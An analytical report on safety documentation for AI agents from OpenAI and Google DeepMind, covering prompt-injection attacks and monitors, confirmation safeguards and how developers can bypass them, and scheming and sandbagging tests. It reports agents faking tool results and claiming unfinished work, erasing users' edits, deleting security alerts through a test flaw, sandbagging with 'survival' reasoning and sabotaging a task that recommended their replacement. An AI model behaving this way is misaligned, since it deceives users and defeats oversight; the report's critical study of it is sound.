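OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent would help people without training in biology. Participants with backgrounds in other sciences took two one-hour quizzes on harmful biology, one about the toxin abrin and one about anthrax. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one.

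| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6, or a rise of 0.6 standard deviations in the average score. It tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that and found no evidence that it was.

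The threshold of 0.6 standard deviations for danger is high. Judging by the published margins of error, it equals about 14 points on the abrin quiz, almost a third of what people scored without the agent. The observed gain was 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. For anthrax, the interval runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11. The study is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one remains possible.

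The participants also had only an hour for each quiz. OpenAI's threat model describes someone who works on a weapon for weeks or months, and its biosafety experts had warned about persistent, resourceful novices. Even so, OpenAI cites the study as evidence that users could not gradually assemble dangerous information over several sessions. The participants used an early version of the product with safeguards in place, so the study is weak evidence of what the model would provide without those safeguards.

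### Prompt-injection monitors without a recall figure

OpenAI says ChatGPT agent has several automated monitors and filters against prompt injection, which it can update quickly when it learns of new attacks. It published no recall or false-alarm rate for any of them, so even the flawed multiplication is impossible for prompt injection.

In January, OpenAI had reported both figures for Operator's single monitor. The missing figure for the new monitors matters because the model alone failed 33% of the time on fetching and leaking data. If the monitors caught 99% of the attacks that got past the model, about 0.3% of all such attacks would succeed. If they caught 79%, as Operator's monitor did before OpenAI updated it, about 7% would.

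OpenAI says it is withholding details of attacks and fixes to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. That is a good reason to keep the attacks private, but a recall figure would be of very little use to an attacker, and OpenAI published one for each biology monitor.

The best evidence about the complete product came after the launch. OpenAI reported in September that the US government's CAISI had found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a prompt injection. The attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on other sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

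The 50% is the success rate of one attack by a team of specialists, so it is a poor measure of the risk on an ordinary web page. But the attack shows that tests of the model can miss a danger entirely. CAISI at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker, and they were dangerous only when combined with an attack on the model.

The missing figure also mattered for OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, because the browser's launch post mostly referred readers to this card on prompt injection, as Willison (2025) complained. Developers have since reported much lower rates for newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for instructions hidden in content that GPT-5.6 models process. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's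 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The companies used different tests, so these figures can't show how much has improved since July 2025.

### The substitute scripts

One of SecureBio's tasks required the agent to use a biological design program. The agent could not install or run it, so it wrote its own scripts as a substitute and presented their output as real results from the program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

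This is a case of unprompted misalignment because nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. Red teamers had already seen deep research reason as if it had tools it lacked, and here its successor told the user a similar fabrication.

An honest mistake seems unlikely, because the agent had written the scripts itself after failing to run the real program. But it could have lost track of that during a long task, and the card includes none of the agent's reasoning that would settle the matter. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts SecureBio made or how often this happened. SecureBio used a helpful-only version, so the agent that customers received might have behaved differently, and OpenAI doesn't report repeating the task with the launch version.

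OpenAI put the finding in the chapter on dangerous capabilities, last in a list of SecureBio's tests, after a DNA design task on which the agent scored almost perfectly. In that context it counts as a failure to use a tool, and is even slightly reassuring, because a model that fakes its results is of little help to someone building a weapon.

The same behaviour is alarming for an ordinary customer. OpenAI advertised the agent for financial models and competitor analysis. If a data source is unavailable and the agent fills the spreadsheet with invented numbers, the user may not find out until someone has acted on them. A confirmation request wouldn't help, because the agent isn't making a purchase or sending a message. OpenAI's table of product risks covers planted instructions, mistakes and harmful requests from users, but not false reports by the agent about its work.

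OpenAI could easily test this by giving the launch version ordinary tasks and a broken tool, then counting how often it reports the failure.

### The missing tests for misalignment

Within days of the launch, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the card did not discuss misalignment. OpenAI had tested earlier models for the ability to scheme and for misaligned tendencies but apparently had not done so for this one. He added that OpenAI's plans seemed to treat autonomy as the main capability that would make a misaligned model dangerous, yet the company didn't appear to measure it. Overall, he thought the card was about as good as the equivalent work from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than any other company's.

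OpenAI's self-improvement tests partly address the complaint about autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry counts several of them as tests of autonomy, including repairing software and replicating research papers, and these do require a model to work through long technical jobs alone. They don't cover acquiring money or servers, which OpenAI had tested for Operator in January. The Index lists no tests for misalignment.

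On misalignment itself, OpenAI could best reply that others had already examined o3. METR and Apollo had found cheating and some deception but no sign of catastrophic scheming, and Bowman and colleagues published fairly favourable results six weeks after the launch. Since the new agent was no better than o3 at hacking or AI research, it had little more power than o3 to cause severe harm, even if misaligned. It also worked on a computer that OpenAI controlled and asked before important actions.

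This argument is reasonable for catastrophic harm but weaker for honesty in everyday tasks. OpenAI had trained both the agent and another model in its family, released less than two months earlier, to refuse financial tasks, yet their refusal rates differed by 9 points. There is no reason to expect behaviours that OpenAI didn't measure to be more stable. The faked tool results, where o3's record does seem to carry over, are a reason for concern.

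It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules required more. The Preparedness Framework provides for safeguards against a misaligned model, but Stein-Perlman considers the conditions that trigger them ambiguous. OpenAI presented the High rating as a matter of misuse by people, and all the safeguards it describes in response address misuse or theft of the model.

OpenAI did collect some relevant data for the launch. In a footnote to the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, OpenAI mentions "the model cheating while browsing". It blocked websites where this had happened before, had a second model check every attempt for pages whose main purpose was to supply the answer, and marked attempts that failed the check as incorrect. OpenAI published the corrected score but not the number of attempts that failed the check. That number would have been useful, even though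 the check couldn't distinguish a deliberate search for answers from an accidental find.

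## Gemini 2.5 Computer Use: the model card of October 2025

On 7 October 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a variant of its general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, trained to operate websites, along with a five-page card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) gives benchmark scores for the variant's skill but no safety results, not even relative ones. Google refers readers to Gemini 2.5 Pro for those. It also excludes the variant from its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

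Google offered the model through its API so that developers could build their own agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), versions of it were already running in Google's browsing agent, Project Mariner, and in parts of Google Search.

### The action loop

At each step, the developer's software sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and a list of recent actions. The model usually replies with a function call, a structured message that proposes an action such as clicking at certain coordinates. The developer's software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the page's address. This repeats until the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety response stops it.

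Operator worked in a similar loop, but OpenAI ran the browser and could pause it or block a site directly. Google can withhold an action or attach a warning to it, but any other safeguards depend on the developer. Google's current developer guide, *Computer use*, advises developers to isolate the agent from other systems, restrict which sites it can visit and keep logs.

The guide's sample code shows how easily a protection can be left out. Its main loop carries out each proposed action without checking whether Google has attached a warning. A later section adds the check, but the sample function there prints the warning and continues without waiting for an answer. A comment marks where the developer should ask the user, so a careful developer will add that step. The sample in Google Cloud's *Computer use model and tool* does wait for the user to answer yes or no.

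Products built on this variant can therefore have very different protections, and Google's card can't describe them all. But they all share the same model, so Google was best placed to test how the model tends to behave.

### Benchmark scores without safety scores

The performance results include tests by Browserbase, an outside company, which ran the competing models on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Source of the score | Gemini variant | OpenAI's computer-using model |
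|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | Browserbase | 65.7% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager (websites) | Official leaderboard | 88.9% | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager (websites) | Browserbase | 79.9% | 61.0% |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | – |

The two WebVoyager scores for OpenAI's model differ by 26 points, which shows how much scores depend on the test set-up. A separate document, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (Google DeepMind, 2025), explains Google's set-up. For instance, Google updated the dates in WebVoyager's 643 tasks and dropped the 84 that were still impossible.

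For Online-Mind2Web, three people reviewed the agent's steps and final answer on each task, and the majority decided whether it had succeeded. The agent failed 31% of the tasks by this measure. Google did not publish how often the agent claimed success in those failed runs, though the same reviewers could have checked this with little extra work.

The card's safety section is much vaguer. Google DeepMind mentions automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming, evaluations by staff outside the development team and a review before release. It then says that results from some internal evaluations are "listed below", but the text that follows describes risks and protections and gives no results.

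Google describes three risks: deliberate misuse, which it says includes prompt injection; mistakes on innocent tasks, such as clicking the wrong button; and harmful or private information in the model's output. Like OpenAI in the Operator card, Google leaves out deliberate misbehaviour by the model itself.

| Kind of test | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Refusal of disallowed content | A reference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's evaluations |
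| Trained safety behaviour specific to agents | A description of the training, with no confirmation recall or prompt-injection rate |
| Unprompted misalignment | Nothing |
| Product safeguard | A description of the safety service, with no error rates |

OpenAI had published figures for three of these four rows in January. The missing figure for confirmation recall is especially unfortunate. Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases, and to ask for confirmation when the developer's standing instructions require it, but readers can't tell how often it asks when there are no such instructions.

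Google warns that the variant may hallucinate because Gemini 2.5 Pro does. In this respect Google was more candid than OpenAI, which left o3's faults out of its May addendum.

### Outside the frontier safety assessment

Google's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protections. Google DeepMind argues that the variant is "not in scope" for an assessment because developers can use it only through the computer-use tool, which only controls browsers and phones. OpenAI had at least argued that its Operator variant inherited o3's rating, whereas Google neither tested its variant nor gave it an inherited rating.

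Restricting an agent to a browser is a weak limit, because much of what people do with computers happens on websites. OpenAI's first Operator was confined to a browser and still rented a cloud server in 60% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't limited to browsers and phones, since Google let developers add their own functions from the start. For the AndroidWorld test, Google added functions to open an app, press and hold, and return to the home screen, and another developer could add one that runs code.

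Google could have made a better argument for the exemption. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on the parent model and its relatives, concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels. A variant with some extra training in using websites probably wouldn't either. But the parent had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level, and Google responded by promising to test its models' cyber capabilities more often. Exempting a new variant a few months later is hard to reconcile with that promise.

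### What Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests can cover

Google DeepMind tested the parent model for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that a model would need to undermine human control. Stealth means getting around basic oversight. In one challenge, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating, but it must avoid being caught by an overseer. Situational awareness means working out facts about its own deployment and using them, for example by changing a configuration file that restricts its tools.

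Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges, with 50 attempts at each. In situational awareness, it did best at giving itself access to a disabled tool, succeeding 42% of the time. On two stealth challenges it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to people. Google concluded that the model often failed to understand its situation or find a credible strategy, and that it had not reached the relevant critical level.

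This evidence supports a reasonable but not conclusive upper limit on the variant's abilities. Training a model to click and type seems unlikely to make it much better at reasoning about its own deployment. However, Google ran these tests on a March 2025 preview, and the variant is based on the June version. An agent that is good at using screens might also change a settings page more easily than a configuration file.

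The stealth challenges give the model a devious objective, so the results are almost no evidence of its own disposition. An outside group tested the parent model's propensity to deceive, using a preview from May. It found that the model was not capable of causing catastrophic harm "on rollouts where it is scheming", which implies that it schemed in at least some runs, but Google gives no rate. The group also thought that minor harms such as reward hacking were possible. This test is the closest the parent's documents come to testing for unprompted misalignment, but it used goals that required deception, scheming or sabotage.

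The parent's prompt-injection results are more worrying. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as an email assistant that could read and send messages, and used three automated methods to search for effective attacks. These are the shares of 500 scenarios in which the best attack from each method made the model send out private information:

| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
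| Actor Critic | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Tree of Attacks | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Google credits the improvement to new training against such attacks. It reports only the best attack from each method, so the figures measure the risk from a determined attacker rather than from an average malicious page. Browsing agents do attract such attackers, but a developer who read only the variant's card would not see these figures.

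They are also a poor guide to the variant's own rate. The email assistant received the planted instructions as text, while the computer-use model receives web pages as screenshots, and its extra training could have made it either more or less resistant. Separately, Google found that the Gemini 2.5 models, including the parent, broke its content rules more often when the input was an image, as it is at every step for the variant, although the rates were low overall.

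### The per-step safety service

Google's main product safeguard is a service outside the model that checks each proposed action before the developer's software carries it out. The current version allows the action, requires confirmation or blocks it. If it requires confirmation, the developer's software should ask the user and then report that the user agreed.

Google Cloud forbids developers to bypass these confirmation requests, but the software can set the field that records the user's agreement to "true" even if nobody was asked. The model card allows the confirmation to come from "a developer or user", while Google Cloud's guide requires developers to ask the end user.

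The card, the launch post and the developer guides give no figures for how many dangerous actions the service catches or how many harmless ones it flags. A service that checks every step needs a very low false-alarm rate. OpenAI's first Operator monitor raised a false alarm on about one in 300 screens. At that rate, a 50-step task would have a 15% chance of at least one needless interruption. A developer whose customers complained would be tempted to weaken the check.

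Checking actions one at a time can also miss problems that are visible only across several actions. In an example from Google Cloud, a user wants to buy a Pixel phone and the agent finds a page offering one free for completing a survey. The agent may fill in the survey, and each click and keystroke could look harmless on its own. A false report at the end of a task is even harder to catch this way, because there may be no suspicious action to check.

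Google added more protections for the agent in its own Chrome browser. A separate model, isolated from untrusted web content, vets the agent's actions, and the browser limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. Developers who use the API have to build comparable protections themselves.

Since 2025 Google has given developers more control over the service. It now lists seven categories of action that may need confirmation, including payments, messages and changes to files, and lets developers switch some of them off. It has also added a detector for instructions planted in screenshots, which is off unless developers turn it on.

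### Computer use in later Gemini models

On 24 June 2026 Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced that Google had trained the model against prompt injection in computer use and was offering businesses two optional safeguards, confirmation for sensitive actions and an automatic stop when the system detects an injection. It gave no success rates for the training or the safeguards. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that no published research or red-team results supported the claims about the training. Google's developer guide no longer lists the 2.5 variant among the supported models.

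When a general model handles computer use itself, there is no longer a separate variant whose behaviour might differ from its parent's, so the general model's card could cover computer use directly. So far, the Flash cards have covered it only as a capability. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 78.4%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), both from July, report 83.0% and 74.0% respectively. None of the three cards reports confirmation recall, a prompt-injection rate or a count of harmful mistakes.

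They do give safety figures, but only as changes from an earlier model in content safety, tone and needless refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for the model that Google now recommends for computer use, reports that the score for unsafe answers across languages got worse by 5.4 percentage points. The card doesn't give the underlying rates, so the rise could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%.

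For dangerous capabilities, most of these cards rely on another model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on Gemini 3 Pro's because Flash is "less capable", which is a sound reason to treat Pro's results as an upper limit for Flash. The argument is weaker for the 3.5 and 3.6 Flash models, which Google compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because both scored higher than 3.1 Pro on OSWorld-Verified and on a test of work in a terminal. Google ran new cybersecurity tests on both, and says its assessments found no material increase in the other dangerous capabilities.

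Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model is about as good at stealth as Gemini 3.1 Pro and better at situational awareness. It can tell when it is in a testing environment but can't bypass the restrictions there. Its ability to recognise tests makes good behaviour in them less reassuring, since it could behave differently elsewhere. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating is based on these results, which come from a predecessor that is weaker overall.

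Google DeepMind claims that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resists prompt injection better than any of its earlier models. The company also monitors Argon's chain of thought and actions for misalignment and stops the model when necessary. This safeguard targets misbehaviour by the model itself, a risk the 2025 card left out.

There is evidence about Gemini's dispositions outside the cards. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a scenario in which Gemini models summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing them. The models sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. When the investigators removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. The scenario was artificial, but people do give these agents work like summarising spreadsheets. If one sentence can change the rate thirtyfold, results from a text conversation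 may not hold for the same model working through screenshots.

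## Later agent models: Codex variants and general-purpose models that use computers

Google eventually built computer use into its general models. OpenAI moved its browser and research agents towards the general models that run the rest of ChatGPT, but it kept training special variants for Codex, its coding agent. Codex takes a programming task, edits files, runs commands and returns the changed code.

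OpenAI published a safety document for each of the five Codex models below. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a dash means OpenAI gave no result. The last column shows whether the document includes tests by Apollo Research, which had earlier examined o1 and o3 for scheming.

| Model | Document | Admits it could not finish | Avoids destructive actions | Apollo's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | Addendum, May 2025 | 0.85 | – | No |
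| GPT-5-Codex | Addendum, September 2025 | – | 0.66 (published in November) | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Full card, November 2025 | – | 0.75 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Addendum, December 2025 | – | 0.76 | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Full card, February 2026 | – | 0.88 | Yes |

### codex-1 and unfinished work

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) came out on 16 May, a week before the Operator addendum, and supplements the same o3 card. OpenAI made codex-1 by training o3 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The training taught it to write code in a style people like, follow instructions precisely and keep running tests until they passed. Each agent worked on an isolated computer in OpenAI's cloud, with no internet access while the model was in control.

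OpenAI planned for harmful requests, planted instructions and coding mistakes, as it had for Operator. It also listed the risk, absent from the Operator card, that Codex might claim to have finished work it had not done. In early testing the agent often did this when a task was extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist.

To correct the habit, OpenAI altered real coding environments and built artificial ones in which something was wrong, such as a missing file. Training penalised the model when its results didn't match its actions and rewarded it for admitting what was missing or uncertain. On a synthetic test set of such situations, the agent correctly said it could not complete the task in 85% of cases, up from 15%.

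This evaluation tests for unprompted misalignment, which the Operator and deep research cards do not. If one in 20 of a programmer's tasks were impossible, the agent would have failed to admit it on about 4% of all tasks before the training and on less than 1% after it. But the test situations resemble the ones OpenAI trained on, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. A model that claimed failure on every task would also score 100%, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent gave up on tasks it could have done.

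It is also unclear which model OpenAI tested before the training. If the 15% figure is for o3 itself, the o3-based Operator probably behaved the same way. If it is for a partly trained codex-1, the coding training may have caused the behavior or made it worse. The answer would have been useful to Operator's customers, but OpenAI reported no such test for Operator a week later. ChatGPT agent passed off the output of its own scripts as that of a program it couldn't run. By July, OpenAI had a method for testing almost exactly this behavior, but it reported no such test for ChatGPT agent either.

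For dangerous capabilities, codex-1 inherited o3's rating of below High. OpenAI argued that the extra training had not substantially changed the model's capabilities, and cited the two models' similar scores on a benchmark of software repairs. Those scores are decent evidence for the AI self-improvement category but little evidence about biology. They also compared codex-1 with the o3 announced in December 2024, whereas the ratings came from the o3 card of April 2025. OpenAI could not reuse its argument for Operator, that the variant had no terminal, because Codex works through one. It reported no outside evaluation of codex-1.

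### GPT-5-Codex on the user's computer

The main change in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (15 September 2025) was that the agent, GPT-5-Codex, could run on the user's own computer as well as in the cloud. OpenAI had warned in the codex-1 addendum that local use would make accidental data destruction possible. The main protection was a sandbox, software that by default cuts off network access and lets the agent edit files only in the current project. Users could approve commands to run outside the sandbox with full access.

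The addendum reports tests of GPT-5-Codex on harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The model refused every malware request in a set written by OpenAI's policy experts and ignored 98% of prompt injections. OpenAI did not repeat the test for unfinished work, and it had no test yet for destructive actions. It built one two months later, when people had already been running the model on their own machines since September. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, the lowest score OpenAI has published for that test.

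GPT-5-Codex did better than o3 in 10 of the 11 categories of baseline safety tests, according to OpenAI's own table, though OpenAI incorrectly wrote that it did better in all of them. The exception was sexual content involving minors, where GPT-5-Codex did slightly worse, giving safe responses in 94.5% of cases compared with 95.7% for o3.

OpenAI reports, without giving the scores, that GPT-5-Codex showed a "significant improvement" on hacking exercises, even though it describes the extra training data as emphasising a human-like coding style. It says its Safety Advisory Group still judged the model's risk to be below High. OpenAI doesn't name the model it compared GPT-5-Codex with. If it was GPT-5, the extra training made the variant better at hacking than the model it was built on, and carrying over GPT-5's risk rating assumes that this won't happen.

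### Addenda that resemble full cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is a full card of 26 pages, with new capability tests and results from three outside groups. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a month later for GPT-5.2-Codex, is 21 pages long and has new tests in all three categories of dangerous capability. The earlier GPT-5-Codex addendum was only seven pages long and relied mostly on the parent model's card. A customer therefore can't tell from a document's title how much OpenAI tested.

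The December addendum also allows a comparison between GPT-5.2-Codex and its parent, GPT-5.2. OpenAI trained both models to refuse help with cyberattacks while assisting with legitimate security work. On a synthetic test set, the parent complied with OpenAI's policy in 99.3% of cases and the variant in 93.9%, so the variant broke the policy almost nine times as often. On data from real use, the compliance rates were 96.6% and 92.1%. OpenAI describes the variant as "slightly below" its parent, which is fair for the compliance rates but understates the increase in violations.

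GPT-5.2-Codex was also weaker against jailbreaks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with unsafe responses rising from 3.3% to 6.7%. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it did not intend the model for conversation. That reasoning is reasonable for a chat test but less so for cyber policy, since a coding agent is what an attacker would want.

OpenAI says in the introduction that the addendum covers training against prompt injection, but the addendum has no section on it and reports no success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had ignored every injection in the November test, so perhaps OpenAI thought the test too easy to be worth repeating, though a harder test would have been more useful than none.

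Some of these scores are unstable even for the same model. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave safe responses in 51.9% of difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 68.4% for the general GPT-5.1 Thinking. In December it reported 59.7% for the same coding model. The coding model's score on emotional reliance, where a user becomes too dependent on the model, fell from 91.7% to 82.6% between the two reports. These changes of about eight and nine points are far larger than the changes in Operator's confirmation recall when it was remeasured.

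### Destructive actions

A programmer may change a file while Codex is working on the same project. When Codex finds code it didn't write, it may restore the old version and erase the programmer's work. OpenAI observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits.

From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards, OpenAI trained against this with a second model that played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent was rewarded for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's new test measured whether a model preserved the user's changes and avoided destructive actions. Nobody in the test asks the model to destroy anything, so it measures unprompted behaviour, although in a situation OpenAI had specifically trained for.

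GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company also added instructions to the Codex command-line program telling the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The card does not say whether the test included these instructions. If the test did, part of the gain comes from the product, and a developer who used the model elsewhere would lose that part.

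A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but noted that a 12% failure rate remained. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers a general-purpose model, gave more reason to worry. It reported a harder test in which agents worked for a long time in a busy project and then had to undo their own changes while leaving the simulated user's work intact.

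| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test: avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Long tasks: preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Long tasks: perfectly reverts its own changes | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the original test and the worst on both measures of the new one. OpenAI chose difficult cases and doesn't say how many there were, so the 0.08 score can't be used to estimate how often a customer would lose work. But the result shows that the earlier improvement was narrow. The model had learned to respect edits that appeared while it was working, but this did not carry over to cleaning up after a long task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 for the cleanup situation, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in almost half of the cases.

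GPT-5.3-Codex's customers would have had to look in the card of a different model to learn this.

### Apollo's tests of the Codex models

Apollo tested the fixed final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, called the "locked checkpoint". This avoids the objection to the o1 card that its dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier version than the one released. According to OpenAI, Apollo found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as able and as inclined to scheme as GPT-5 and other recent models. Like them, it sometimes falsified data, pretended to have completed tasks, broke rules or denied what it had done.

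On specific tasks, however, Apollo found elevated rates of sandbagging and of falsely claimed completion, which it thought might indicate a greater tendency towards reward hacking than in GPT-5. OpenAI gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was. OpenAI had found false claims of completion in codex-1 six months earlier and trained against them. Its own test for unfinished work would have been the obvious follow-up, but the card doesn't include it.

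METR spent two weeks testing the same checkpoint, mostly to estimate what it could do alone. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. It did not believe that sandbagging significantly affected this estimate. Apollo's finding doesn't contradict that, because it concerned particular tasks in a different set of tests.

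OpenAI included no results from Apollo in the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum. Its only outside evaluator was Irregular, a security company that measured hacking ability. Apollo's score for GPT-5.2-Codex appeared seven weeks later, as a comparison in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. The score came from a sabotage test in which Apollo explicitly told each model to compromise another AI model through fine-tuning. On the best of ten attempts at each task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.66. GPT-5.3-Codex also beat human experts in machine learning.

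These scores measure capability, since the models were following instructions. The tasks were short and didn't test whether the sabotage would escape detection. Apollo sensibly concluded that a developer can no longer rely mainly on the argument that its model can't do such things. That makes evidence about disposition more important.

OpenAI reports that Apollo, which tested a "near-final, representative" version this time, found low but non-zero rates of covert deception, similar to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions contained no goal that would explain it. In some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

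Sandbagging could also distort the risk ratings. The effect is limited in biology, because OpenAI already treated the model as High. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI ruled out a High rating because the model's scores were too low, but it mentions no check for sandbagging. Apollo did not report sandbagging on that kind of work, so the rating is probably sound, but it would be easier to trust if OpenAI had said that someone checked.

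Apollo also noticed that 0.55% of the tokens (pieces of text) in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, so a multilingual monitor could probably still follow the reasoning, though a human reader might not.

In one of OpenAI's own hacking exercises, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many security alerts that it was not allowed to finish. It then found a flaw in OpenAI's test set-up, deleted the alerts and completed the exercise. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI calls this "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and treats it as a sign of skill. As with deep research and the published solutions, the run is also evidence of how the model is disposed to behave. The model's job was to break in and evade detection, so deleting alerts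 may have been within the rules, but the flaw was in the test set-up rather than in the network it was supposed to attack. Whether exploiting the flaw was cheating depends on what OpenAI had told the model about its limits.

### Monitoring Codex inside OpenAI

OpenAI also gathered evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex from its own staff's use of the model. Around September 2025 it began monitoring internally deployed models for misalignment, and by February 2026 the monitoring covered all internal Codex use in standard set-ups. OpenAI says the results suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex has "a low propensity for misalignment".

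In principle this is better evidence than any artificial scenario, because the model is doing real work in the product's own setting for people who aren't trying to provoke it. However, OpenAI published no figures, so readers don't know how many sessions the monitor examined, what it flagged or how much it missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring can't prevent harm because it happens only after the fact. The company also acknowledges that it has no robust tests of long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

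OpenAI gave far more detail about the protections against misuse. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI adapted the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT agent to look for cyberattacks. On challenging test material, the second stage caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of dangerous responses. About 63% of its alarms on prompts and 76% of those on responses were false.

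Red teamers then spent 3,526 hours attacking this monitor. They found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests, and confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AISI needed only about ten hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when the institute could retry each one up to 200 times. OpenAI still considered the risk low enough, partly because it would be able to detect and ban attackers.

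The red teamers used earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, with the monitor attached. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much, which is plausible for a monitor that examines text. The red teaming focused on stopping hostile users, and the monitor would not help a programmer whose agent falsely claims to have run tests and passed them.

### New models behind ChatGPT agent, Atlas and deep research

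OpenAI retired Operator as a separate product soon after launching ChatGPT agent. OpenAI (2025) said in its July release notes that it would retire Operator's site within weeks, and Wikiwand's *OpenAI Operator* gives the shutdown date as 31 August 2025. The o3 version had been available for about 100 days by then.

The ChatGPT agent card describes a new model from the o3 family. The AI Agent Index later listed general models for the product, including GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1, and noted that the selection changes as OpenAI retires older models. If these models run the agent, rather than just being available in ChatGPT, the card's July 2025 figures no longer apply to the model customers use. Those figures include the 91% confirmation recall and the 33% success rate for attacks that fetch and leak private data. The newer model could be much better, but the card has no results for it.

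OpenAI soon discontinued ChatGPT Atlas, the browser whose launch post had relied on the same card. It replaced the browser with a desktop app that includes an agent called ChatGPT Work, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. On its help page *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users to save their bookmarks and history before 9 August 2026.

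Letting an agent browse while logged in remained dangerous after the move. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* mentions research in which hostile web pages tricked AI browsers into exposing login details, and advises companies to give the replacement access only to the accounts each task requires.

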